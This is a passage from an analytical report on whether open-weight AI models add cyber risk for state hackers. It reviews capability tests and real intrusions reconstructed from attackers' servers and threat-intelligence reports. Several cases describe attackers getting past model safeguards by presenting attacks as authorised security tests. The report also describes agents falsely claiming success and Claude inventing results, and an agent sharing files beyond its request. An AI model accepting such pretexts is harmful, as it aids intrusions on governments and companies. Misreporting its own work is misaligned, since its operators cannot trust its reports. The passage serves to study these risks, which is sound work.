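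The Last Ones also gave the model initial access to the network, so it did not test a step that is a serious obstacle for novices. This omission matters less for state hackers, who already know how to steal passwords and trick employees. The range does cover the part of an intrusion that takes up much of a skilled operator's time.

Other test conditions probably made the open models look weaker than they would be if a state used them. AISI did little to optimize the performance of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A state unit could build better software around a model, let it use more tokens, or train it further on records of the unit's own intrusions.

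Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI gave a copy extra training for hacking. Even that copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of cyber risk. The result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it is little evidence about K3.1 Pro, which started from a much higher level of hacking ability.

The American model gpt-oss also shows that a state doesn't need a Chinese one. When CAISI compared open-weight models in late 2025, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, K2 Thinking led gpt-oss by 50.5% to 42.2%. A state hacking unit choosing a free model at that time would have lost little by using gpt-oss, so preventing distillation by Chinese companies would not have deprived it of much.

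If the tests were a good guide to real attacks, one might expect to have seen more such attacks by now. In November 2026 the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new models, or they may be getting in unnoticed. Defenders and alarms may also stop these models more often than results from the test ranges suggest. K3.1 Pro's weights were either unreleased or newly released when the NCSC gave its warning, so it is too early to judge that model by this evidence.

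### People with and without a model

The model worked alone in all these tests. A state hacking unit already has skilled people, and the tests do not measure how much more those people could do with K3.1 Pro. A contest between models and human hackers wouldn't measure it either. To measure it, researchers would need a controlled trial in which similar hackers attempt similar tasks with and without a model.

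Meta ran an early trial of this kind in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. It asked 62 staff volunteers, half of them experienced in hacking, to attempt one challenge using only the internet, then a different one with Llama's help as well. Meta found no significant improvement. Everyone used the model second, when they might have been warmed up or tired, so the order could have affected the result. More importantly, Llama 3.1 could not have come close to completing a cyber range by itself, so the result is very weak evidence about current models.

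A trial would need many participants to detect a moderate benefit to expert hackers from using a model. Suppose half of skilled hackers can complete a task without the model and 65% can complete it with the model. If each person makes one attempt, researchers would need about 170 hackers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. An intelligence service is unlikely to provide 340 operators for such a study, and even less likely to publish the result.

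Professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, would be a reasonable substitute for state hackers. Researchers would need fewer of them if each did several tasks, some with the model and some without. But to measure marginal risk, the testers should have last year's open-weight model on the comparison tasks rather than no AI. The networks should also have defenders. An expert with K3.1 Pro might succeed no more often than before but attack five networks in the time one used to take, so researchers would need to count completed intrusions per week as well as the success rate.

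## Intrusions reconstructed from attackers' own servers

Attackers sometimes leave a record of what an AI model did for them. They usually work from rented servers, and if a server's files are open to the internet, anyone who finds it can copy the hacking tools, the stolen data and the AI agent's logs. Security companies search for these open directories, and in 2026 they found several that belonged to people hacking with AI. The logs help distinguish the model's work from the person's, which victims can seldom do, but they are much weaker evidence of who the person was or worked for.

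### An agent that compromised nothing

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the fullest reconstruction on 30 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. The hacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, used the messaging app Telegram to send tasks to an agent built on Hermes Agent, free software that lets a model use a computer. A DeepSeek model made the agent's decisions.

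The agent exposed the operation. After a request on Telegram, it began sharing files from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, which put the operator's scripts, target lists and account keys, as well as the agent's logs, on the open internet.

In one recovered session, from 7 May, the agent downloaded a published exploit for one program, found 84 systems running that program and tried to break in, but the exploit needed settings that the vulnerable target did not have. The agent then compared ten families of software, picked a more widely used program with a more serious flaw, and counted 25,209 systems running it in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit for this flaw needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found none on those three systems or on more than 50 others.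 The log ends there, and Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task.

The operator attacked more than 460 targets across all methods, and every confirmed success came from manual attacks. The operator used conventional scripts to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems. The operator also manually attacked a Malaysian government body over several days. The true number of victims may be higher, because the operator deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 found the server.

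The attacks described as manual may still have involved AI. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful attacks. The operator had also limited the storage of Codex conversations, so Unit 42 could not tell whether Codex had helped. OpenAI said that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

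Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes seems too generous. Even 100 hours would mean 2.5 hours for each of the 40 addresses it probed, and an ordinary script can also check 40 addresses in minutes. The agent was more useful when it gave up on one program and chose a more promising one, which a simple script would not do.

Unit 42 also argues that the agent failed only narrowly, since nothing but the targets' settings stopped it. The numbers are compatible with that. Suppose 1% of the systems running the second program had a page open to anyone. The agent would still have found none among 50 systems about 60% of the time:

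0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

But 1% of 25,209 is about 250 systems in China alone. Although some of them would have had a patched version of the program, a longer search could well have found a victim.

Unit 42 did not tie the operator to a state. It describes an opportunist, and the agent had been attacking ordinary systems inside China, which would be strange targets for a Chinese government unit. The operator used DeepSeek's hosted service, so the misuse did not depend on open weights, and DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account. Weak safeguards probably mattered more, since Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models likely led the operator to pick DeepSeek.

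### Attacks on governments in Asia

Hunt.io, a company that scans the internet for attackers' servers, has described three campaigns with more serious results. In June 2026 it found an open directory of 2,431 files, which it analysed in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). The operators had broken into a Thai government system and taken employees' names, national ID numbers and positions. They had also taken source code from an Afghan government application, along with passwords that gave access to citizens' complaints. In Taiwan, they had compromised a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms equipment maker. In the United States, they had only scanned two NASA addresses and prepared fake copies of two local-government websites.

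Hunt.io found hundreds of files of model output. Claude Code carried out commands and continued work across sessions, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning, including reworking failed exploits. Claude Code can run with other companies' models, so its name in the logs does not prove that a Claude model took part. The files also do not show exactly how the work was divided. The operators broke into the Thai system with a standard public tool for a common type of database attack, and test entries they left in the database suggest that a person was working in it directly.

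The evidence for Chinese operators is the language of the notes, the servers in Hong Kong and the choice of targets. Hunt.io calls this consistent with a China-based actor but does not name a group. Deepwatch, another security company, labelled the campaign "Chinese State-Sponsored" when it retold the case, although investigators had not established a state link.

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko, describes an intrusion with a more clearly political target. In July the operator let an agent run inside the ministry's network without approving its commands. The five recovered agent logs show it looking for ways to gain more control of a machine and searching folders that held personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that any data had left the ministry, and it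 could not tell how the operator first got in. Besides the agent, the operator had a custom implant, stolen passwords and scripts written for the ministry's internal systems. The clues to the operator's identity, a password containing a Chinese word and an account with a Chinese search service, are weak. Hunt.io does not name the model behind the agent.

The worst-hit victim in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) was the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator took control of government systems there and copied 822 account records and some patients' health information. The operator also got into a university's campus-card system and an educational AI platform. Targets outside China included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party, but Hunt.io does not list either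 among its confirmed compromises.

This operator built software that split each job among several agents and could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. The agents organised the work and wrote reports, while the break-ins still depended on conventional scripts, published exploits and leaked passwords. Splitting the work also spread mistakes. The operator's written rules required reproducible results for any finding, but one agent recorded a successful attack without good evidence, and later agents treated the claim as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the software kept assigning tasks that assumed the attack had worked.

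Some requests went directly to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's services, and others went through private addresses that the operator controlled. The private addresses for DeepSeek and Claude were probably both relays to hosted services. The DeepSeek address could have led to a self-hosted copy, but the Claude address was similar, and nobody can download Claude. The operator is unlikely to have been a Chinese state unit, because the deepest break-in was at a Beijing government office.

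### The Taiwanese government intrusion

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government, which a source told the Financial Times was Taiwan's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the attack to 1–4 July and counts 12 waves of activity. Starting from one government portal, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then extended to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and government IT suppliers, though Tenable's summary does not make clear how many of these were compromised.

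Dream's researchers were most struck by how the tool kept re-ranking its options. When one route failed, it sent another agent to search the internet for a new approach, according to the Financial Times account reported in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Security Affairs). The Zhuhai operator's agent behaved similarly, but with much less success.

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) claims more autonomy for the attack in its headline than the Taiwanese government did. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack but said the hackers had combined manual work with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw, another free agent program (Al-Monitor, 2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, since a person could have chosen the targets and left the agents alone for long periods. The ministry's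 account is still safer to rely on, because Taiwan investigated the affected systems and Dream had a new finding to publicise.

The model has not been identified. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* says that the attackers allegedly built their tool from open-source agents, but such agents can run just as easily on a closed model as on an open-weight one. The attacker's identity is also uncertain. Tenable refers to a suspected China-linked operator, while the ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. A Reuters story carried by WDEZ noted that the ministry's statement did not mention China. The suspicion is plausible because Chinese attacks on Taiwan are common, but that is not evidence about this attack.

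### CrowdStrike's four groups

The American security company CrowdStrike examined servers that four hacking groups had left open between May and August 2026. It found that all four groups used mostly Claude, together with DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED.

- A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 Argentine health-care organisations, and CrowdStrike saw evidence that it stole medical records from at least one. One agent directed each attack and another carried it out.
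- A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. A person chose each course of action after the agents had scouted the target, and the agents then attacked by themselves. The group reached Claude through a relay service in China.
- A Russian-speaking group, apparently after money, compromised several targets with simpler, publicly available tools.
- An Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled of the four, still got into several Indonesian government sites and one Bangladeshi one.

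CrowdStrike identified the groups by language and tied none of them to a state. People did some of the initial probing. The groups used no new exploits, but they attacked well-known weaknesses faster and in greater numbers than they could have by hand. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to such campaigns is now the budget for running the models rather than engineering complexity.

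The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an open server that DFIR researchers found in the spring. Someone had used it to scan millions of systems for one known flaw and exploit more than 900 of them, with Claude Code and OpenClaw supporting the work.

These groups do not fit the argument about distilled models well. The companies that run Claude and DeepSeek's hosted service could have stopped much of the activity, but the groups got past Claude's safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorised security tests. An open-weight model would mainly have been cheaper and more private, and most of the groups evidently valued Claude's abilities more.

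### Vapor Panda: a state-linked group with DeepSeek

The case closest to Anthropic's warning became public on 29 October 2026. In *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group had used DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack many high-value targets at once. CrowdStrike has followed the group, which it calls Vapor Panda, since 2021. The group's AI agents ran on ARTEX, a tool that Chinese developers had built for testing networks.

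In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts because the server controlling the agents intermittently exposed its files, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

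The number of victims depends on the standard of proof. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts it at about 140, because CrowdStrike said that some 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or showed evidence of a break-in that it accepted with moderate confidence. But *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations. Nine is the better figure for intrusions in which the attackers clearly did more than break in. It is already a lot for 11 days, given that the group worked extensively inside the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

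The agents issued most of the commands. CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Much of the extra activity may have been wasted, as it was in Fengtai, so the higher rate does not mean 37 times as much espionage. A person also stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent access keys from a 2022 data export and another from a 2024 leak, and the agent used them to read email and reach the internal network. A novice with the same model would not have had this collection of old credentials.

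In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI's run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, and with Claude Opus about $85. Assuming the same average prices:

V4-Pro: 14 × $1.19 ≈ $17

Opus: 14 × $85 = $1,190

If all 200 targets had needed that much, the campaign would have cost about $3,300 or $238,000. A small team could start the cheaper campaign without seeking funding. These figures are only a rough guide because CrowdStrike does not say which DeepSeek model the group used. The lower figure also assumes hosted use, and a private copy would probably cost more to run.

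CrowdStrike's attribution is stronger than those in the other cases because it connects the campaign to a group with a known history, not just to a language. But Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim has confirmed the attribution.

ARTEX also shows that withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have copies, and the same would be true of a model's weights. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October and described a campaign in which an attacker using ARTEX and Claude agents stole data from financial institutions. The tool's author withdrew it the next day, but Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. In November the FBI said that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

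The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that warns organisations about security flaws, was another ARTEX target. It said an autonomous agent had gone from first access to full control of a machine in 12 minutes, using two previously unknown flaws. This is the main exception to the pattern of attacks using old weaknesses, though it is unclear whether a model found the flaws or a person supplied them.

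Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, again by Chinese speakers. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers broke in manually, explored for about a day and then paused for two weeks. After they installed the agent's implant, they needed three to four days to take over the most powerful accounts on the network. Kaspersky did not link the attackers to a known group.

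Zorz also writes that the language model ran on the attackers' own command server. If that is literally true, it would be the only self-hosted model in these cases. But the server may have run only the agent software, which sent prompts to a hosted model.

### The three questions put to each case

In the table, "developer accused" means that American companies or agencies accuse the developer of unauthorised distillation. Nobody has traced the hacking skill used in any of these cases to a teacher model. The agencies' September advisory names DeepSeek's V3 and R1 but not V4-Pro.

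| Case | Model | Distilled from a rival's? | Self-hosted? | State user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai operator (Unit 42) | DeepSeek | Developer accused | No | No tie found |
| Afghan, Thai and Taiwanese targets (Hunt.io) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Developer accused | Not reported | Suspected Chinese operators, no group named |
| Thai finance ministry (Hunt.io) | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
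| Fengtai government and others (Hunt.io) | Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek | Qwen's and DeepSeek's developers accused | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Taiwanese government (Dream) | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | Suspected link to China |
| Four groups (CrowdStrike) | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | DeepSeek accused | Claude no, DeepSeek not reported | No tie reported |
| Mass scanning (The DFIR Report) | Claude Code, model not reported | Unknown | Unknown | No tie reported |
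| South Korean finance (CrowdStrike) | Claude, possibly others | Unknown for any others | Claude no | Unknown |
| Dutch institute | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| African and Latin American education (Kaspersky) | Not reported | Unknown | Possibly | No group named |
| Vapor Panda (CrowdStrike) | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | DeepSeek accused | Not reported | Yes, according to CrowdStrike |

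No case has a confirmed yes in all three columns. Vapor Panda comes closest, but it is not confirmed whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines. It had less reason to do so than most users. An American or Thai hacker might worry about what DeepSeek records, but a Chinese state group has little to fear from a Chinese company that its own government can control. If Vapor Panda used the hosted service, an American ban on open weights would not have affected it, but DeepSeek could have cut the group off if it had recognised the activity and been free to act.

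The cases are better evidence that models save labour. In several of them, people with ordinary skills attacked more targets than they could have handled alone, and Vapor Panda did the same with better access and better-chosen victims. But these logs aren't enough to determine the marginal risk of a DeepSeek model. That would require knowing how Vapor Panda would have done with an older open-weight model, or with Claude through a relay, as the Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's earlier report used it.

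### Who leaves a server open

Most of these cases came to light because somebody made a mistake, so they are a poor sample of hackers who use AI. Suppose 90 amateurs and 10 state units do so. Each amateur has a 10% chance of leaving a server open, and each state unit, being more disciplined, has a 1% chance:

amateurs found = 90 × 0.10 = 9

state units found = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

In this invented example, state units make up a tenth of the hackers but only about 1% of the recovered cases. This is why finding few state cases among open servers is weak evidence that states are not using these models. Vapor Panda's exposed controller shows that state groups can be careless too.

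AI agents can also bias this evidence by exposing the servers themselves. The Zhuhai operator was otherwise fairly careful, emptying folders after use and limiting what Codex stored, but the agent shared the home directory. Hackers who rely heavily on agents may therefore be discovered more often than those who work by hand, which would make AI look more common in hacking than it is.

After the attack on the Thai finance ministry, Hunt.io searched for other servers with the characteristic traces of Hermes Agent and got 575 hits for publicly readable result files. The number of attacks is smaller, because Hermes has many legitimate users. Such a search also finds only software whose traces investigators already know, so it would miss a state agency using private tools.

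Even a complete log consists partly of the agent's own reports of success, which can be unreliable, as the false claim in the Fengtai campaign shows. Evidence from victims' machines can correct these reports, but it also has gaps. Vapor Panda's operators told their agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's sensor, so the nine confirmed intrusions may leave out the ones CrowdStrike was least able to detect. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 in only part of October, though some of that increase may come from searching more thoroughly.

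AI companies can find attackers who use their services, even those who never leave a server open. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the Claude users whose operations the company disrupted. But AI companies cannot see a disciplined state unit running a downloaded model on its own machines, and such a unit is unlikely to leave its files in an open directory. Because investigators have no good way of finding such a case, the absence of a confirmed one is much less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

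## Threat-intelligence reports on state hacking groups

Some security companies track state hacking groups for years and recognise them by their malware, servers and choice of victims, so they can study even groups that never leave a server open. In August 2026 one such company, TeamT5 of Taiwan, made the broadest claim yet about states and open-weight models when it said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models. Bloomberg reported the claim in a story that NDTV also ran, as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

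### What TeamT5 counted

TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from hackers it ties to the Chinese government, and it described what three groups did with the models:

- Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits.
- Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.
- Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

Teleboyi gained little, since an ordinary script can collect 1,000 addresses in minutes. Chinese contractors had automated this kind of work long before they had AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a scanning platform whose builders worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army. The builders operated from 2018 until June 2026. Writing exploits is harder, but Bloomberg does not report whether Grimfengxi's exploits worked.

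The doubling is hard to interpret because Bloomberg gives no starting number, no dates and no definition of an attack. If TeamT5 counted attempts, a group could double its attacks, succeed half as often and have the same number of victims. Other counts of Chinese hacking differ widely.

| Source | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Daily intrusion attempts on critical infrastructure | Doubled from 2023 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025 |
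| Cisco Talos, a security research team | Its own investigations of China-linked activity | Up nearly 75% from 2024 to 2025 |
| TeamT5 | Attacks by state-affiliated groups | More than doubled since the groups adopted AI |

The bureau's figures, reported in Taipei Times (2026), give reason to doubt that DeepSeek caused the rise in Chinese attacks on Taiwan. Attempts doubled from 1.23 million a day in 2023 to 2.46 million in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. They rose only to 2.63 million in 2025, when hackers could use R1 nearly all year. But most of these attempts must be automated probes, and a few hundred extra skilled intrusions would not be noticeable in such large totals. The count also stops before 2026, when the groups may have done most of their work with AI.

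TeamT5's count could also rise because AI makes attacks easier to notice. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a month and TeamT5 detects 10. If the group hands the work to a clumsy AI agent and TeamT5 then detects 21 of 100, the count more than doubles without any increase in attacks. This worry is realistic, since the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited by Woodward and Rogoyski).

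To separate the effect of AI from everything else, TeamT5 would need to compare the groups that adopted it with similar groups that did not:

effect of AI = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

If groups that adopted AI went from 10 attacks a month to 21 while the others went from 10 to 16, AI would account for about 5 of the 11 extra attacks. That estimate could be too high if Beijing gave the adopters more staff at the same time. The comparison would also measure the uplift from AI in general, not the marginal risk of DeepSeek's models.

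TeamT5's findings are fairly good evidence that Chinese state groups use DeepSeek, but they provide little information about how much the groups gain from it.

### Why DeepSeek and not Kimi

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards. They also want Western models, but bypassing their safeguards takes much more effort. TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3 and believed hackers found it too expensive to run.

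Moonshot had released K3's weights only four weeks earlier, so the lack of incidents means little. AISI later paid about $42 per successful attack with K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size, so the cost of hosted use should not stop a state group, but the cost of buying machines that can hold the weights might. TeamT5's cost explanation therefore makes most sense if at least some of these groups want to host their own models, although Bloomberg does not report how any of them ran DeepSeek.

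Cost also matters more if the user is a small contractor rather than the state itself. CyCraft, another Taiwanese security firm, found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000. It sold to at least four hacking groups, one of which had activity that overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, a group the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. A private server for K3 would probably cost the startup as much as it earns from several sales.

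Two of the five users in the story about DeepSeek, however, chose closed American models. The startup's staff used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, asking it to help build software for decrypting an employee's stolen Signal messages. TeamT5 also saw a group called Slime22 use Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company, after posing as an engineer running security tests.

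### Traces of AI in malware

Logs like TeamT5's are rare. More often, researchers have only the malware and must infer from the code whether a model helped write it.

Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, investigated a group it calls SilkParasite, which spied on governments across Central Asia. The investigation began around October 2025 with one infection at a government body that deals with economic decisions. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) reports that the investigation found seven families of remote access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from elsewhere. Five of the families were new to researchers. Bitdefender counted about 65 infections with the main tool, though some machines may have been counted more than once. It links the group to China with medium confidence, citing shared tools, network addresses and the choice of victims.

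Bitdefender also has only medium confidence that the programmers used AI. They left test functions in one finished program and placeholder encryption keys in two programs. Two tools in different programming languages had nearly the same design, as if someone had given a model one specification and asked it to write the tool in each language.

Human programmers do all of these things too. Suppose programmers who use AI leave such traces twice as often as those who don't. An investigator who began with even odds would then reach:

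2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 67%

A second, equally strong clue would raise this to 80% only if the two clues were independent. Leftover tests and placeholder keys may not be, since one careless programmer could leave both. Bitdefender found its clearest sign of AI in the phishing documents rather than the malware, and a group can easily use a model to generate a fake advertisement without using one to write malware.

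Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on security policy, finds the case more persuasive. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* calls it the first compelling example of a competent espionage group making AI part of its normal work. Publishing a group's tools used to set it back badly. If a model helps SilkParasite write replacements quickly, exposure does less damage, and a wider variety of tools makes it harder for investigators to connect its attacks. Attack counts like TeamT5's would not measure this benefit.

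The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast SilkParasite worked with or without AI. Zugec writes that malware of this standard "remains firmly the work of human professionals". Bitdefender does not identify a model, and almost any recent model, open or closed, could have given this kind of programming help.

Trend Micro's researchers found more direct traces. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), which covers January to June, describes three cases with links to China:

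- Earth Krahang, which targets governments and defence organisations, used AI to improve a published exploit so that it could scan for vulnerable servers on a large scale. The group had installed Trae, a programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, on the server that controlled its attacks.
- Earth Naga built a malicious script through repeated prompts to a model. It left the model's replies in the code as comments, across several versions.
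- An unidentified group, possibly Earth Lamia, set Claude Code loose inside an organisation in Thailand after presenting the attack as an authorised test. The agent scanned the network, tried known exploits and collected passwords.

Earth Naga's leftover replies are much stronger evidence than SilkParasite's placeholder keys, because a human programmer has no reason to write them. But TrendAI does not identify the model behind either Earth Krahang's exploit or Earth Naga's script. Trae's presence suggests a preference for Chinese tools but does not point to a particular model. TrendAI names only one AI product as having carried out an attack, and that product is American.

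Broader surveys suggest that models mostly helped with work the groups already did. *State of Security* (2026), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concluded that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven hacking. The company reached a similar conclusion about malware in the first half of 2026, when hackers used AI to augment existing methods rather than to run fully autonomous attacks. Both assessments predate Vapor Panda's campaign of October 2026, in which AI agents issued most of the commands.

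### Russia, North Korea and Iran

The clearest case of a state-linked group using an open-weight model comes from Russia. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described LAMEHUG, a program that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

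LAMEHUG contained plain-language descriptions of tasks, such as gathering information about the computer and copying documents. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. Google later identified the same malware and said it was the first that Google had seen query a language model during a live operation.

Qwen probably added very little, since a programmer could have written these few commands in advance. Having the model write them keeps them out of the malware's file, so antivirus software has less to recognise, but the malware then needs an internet connection. LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face, so the open weights gave APT28 no secrecy. Hugging Face could have blocked the access, and defenders could have looked for the traffic. LAMEHUG looks like an experiment. It is also doubtful that this version of Qwen was distilled,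 because Alibaba released it in 2024, about a year before the distillation campaign that the US agencies accuse the company of.

APT28, which TrendAI calls Pawn Storm, did not need AI for its more serious work. TrendAI reports that the group began 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office. It also says that Russia-aligned hackers used commercial AI, but it does not attribute any of the Russian campaigns it describes to AI.

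North Korea is closer to the kind of country that might gain most from downloading a model, one with no frontier developer of its own. Sanctions leave it short of advanced chips, and TrendAI doubts that its power grid could reliably supply large AI systems. TrendAI predicts that it will rely on servers abroad, Western and Chinese models, and training in Russia. North Korea already experiments with AI on some of the hundreds of servers it runs around the world. Ordinary rented servers would be too small for the largest open-weight models, so it may well use a hosted service or a smaller model.

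The documented uses are more mundane. North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs abroad under false identities, use ChatGPT and similar tools to improve their résumés and answer interview questions in real time. They also use face-swapping software. Those who are hired can earn money for the government and sometimes spy on their employers. The scheme requires fluent English more than hacking skill, and older models could already write fluent English.

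Google Cloud also reports that groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in using AI to find software flaws. The groups try to get past safeguards by telling the model to act as a security expert, and they add specialised security datasets to their systems. These datasets could make open-weight models more attractive, because a group can train a downloaded model on private data without sharing the data with Google.

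Evidence of AI use by Iranian hackers depends on what the reporting company can observe. TrendAI reports no use of AI in the Iran-aligned campaigns it describes, which include tampering with fuel-tank gauges in the United States. But in January 2025 Google, which can see the prompts sent to Gemini, reported that Iranian groups were the model's heaviest users among the government-backed hackers it tracked. TrendAI sees the attacks, and AI help with research or translation leaves little trace on a victim's computer.

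TrendAI reports that the Iranian group Earth Vetala used its own tools as well as a backdoor (a program that keeps access open) rented from a Russian-speaking criminal service. If Iran can rent working malware, a downloaded model adds little marginal risk unless it improves on that malware.

### Anthropic's espionage case of 2025

Claude, a closed model, gave a state at least as much help as any of these programs. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The operators built software around Claude Code, told the model it was doing defensive security testing, and used the software against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

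According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Most of the tools were free and unsophisticated. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

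Anthropic's percentage estimates how much of the work Claude did. It does not measure how many more secrets the group stole than it would have without Claude. The labour saved may also be smaller than the percentage suggests. If a person used to spend 100 hours on a set of intrusions and now spends 15, the saving is 85 hours, but it falls to 55 if the operators need 30 more hours to check false findings.

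Anthropic could intervene because it could read the prompts. It banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded by the time it detected the campaign.

| Group | Model | Distilled from a rival's? | Self-hosted? | State user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi, Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Developer accused | Not reported | Yes, according to TeamT5 |
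| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Developer accused | Not reported | Yes, according to TeamT5 |
| Slime22 | Claude Code, model not reported | Unknown | Not reported | Not stated |
| Startup found by CyCraft | ChatGPT | No accusation | No | Contractor with a possible state-backed customer |
| SilkParasite | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | Link to China, medium confidence |
| Earth Krahang, Earth Naga | Unidentified | Unknown | Unknown | China-aligned, according to TrendAI |
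| Possibly Earth Lamia | Claude Code, model not reported | Unknown | Not reported | Uncertain |
| APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder | No accusation about this version | No | Yes, moderate confidence |
| GTG-1002 | Claude | No accusation | No | Yes, high confidence |

The groups TeamT5 reported on come closest to a yes in every column, as Vapor Panda did, but in both cases nobody has reported whether the hackers ran the weights themselves. The rows may overlap with one another and with the intrusions found on open servers, because each security company uses its own names for groups.

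### Freedom from observation

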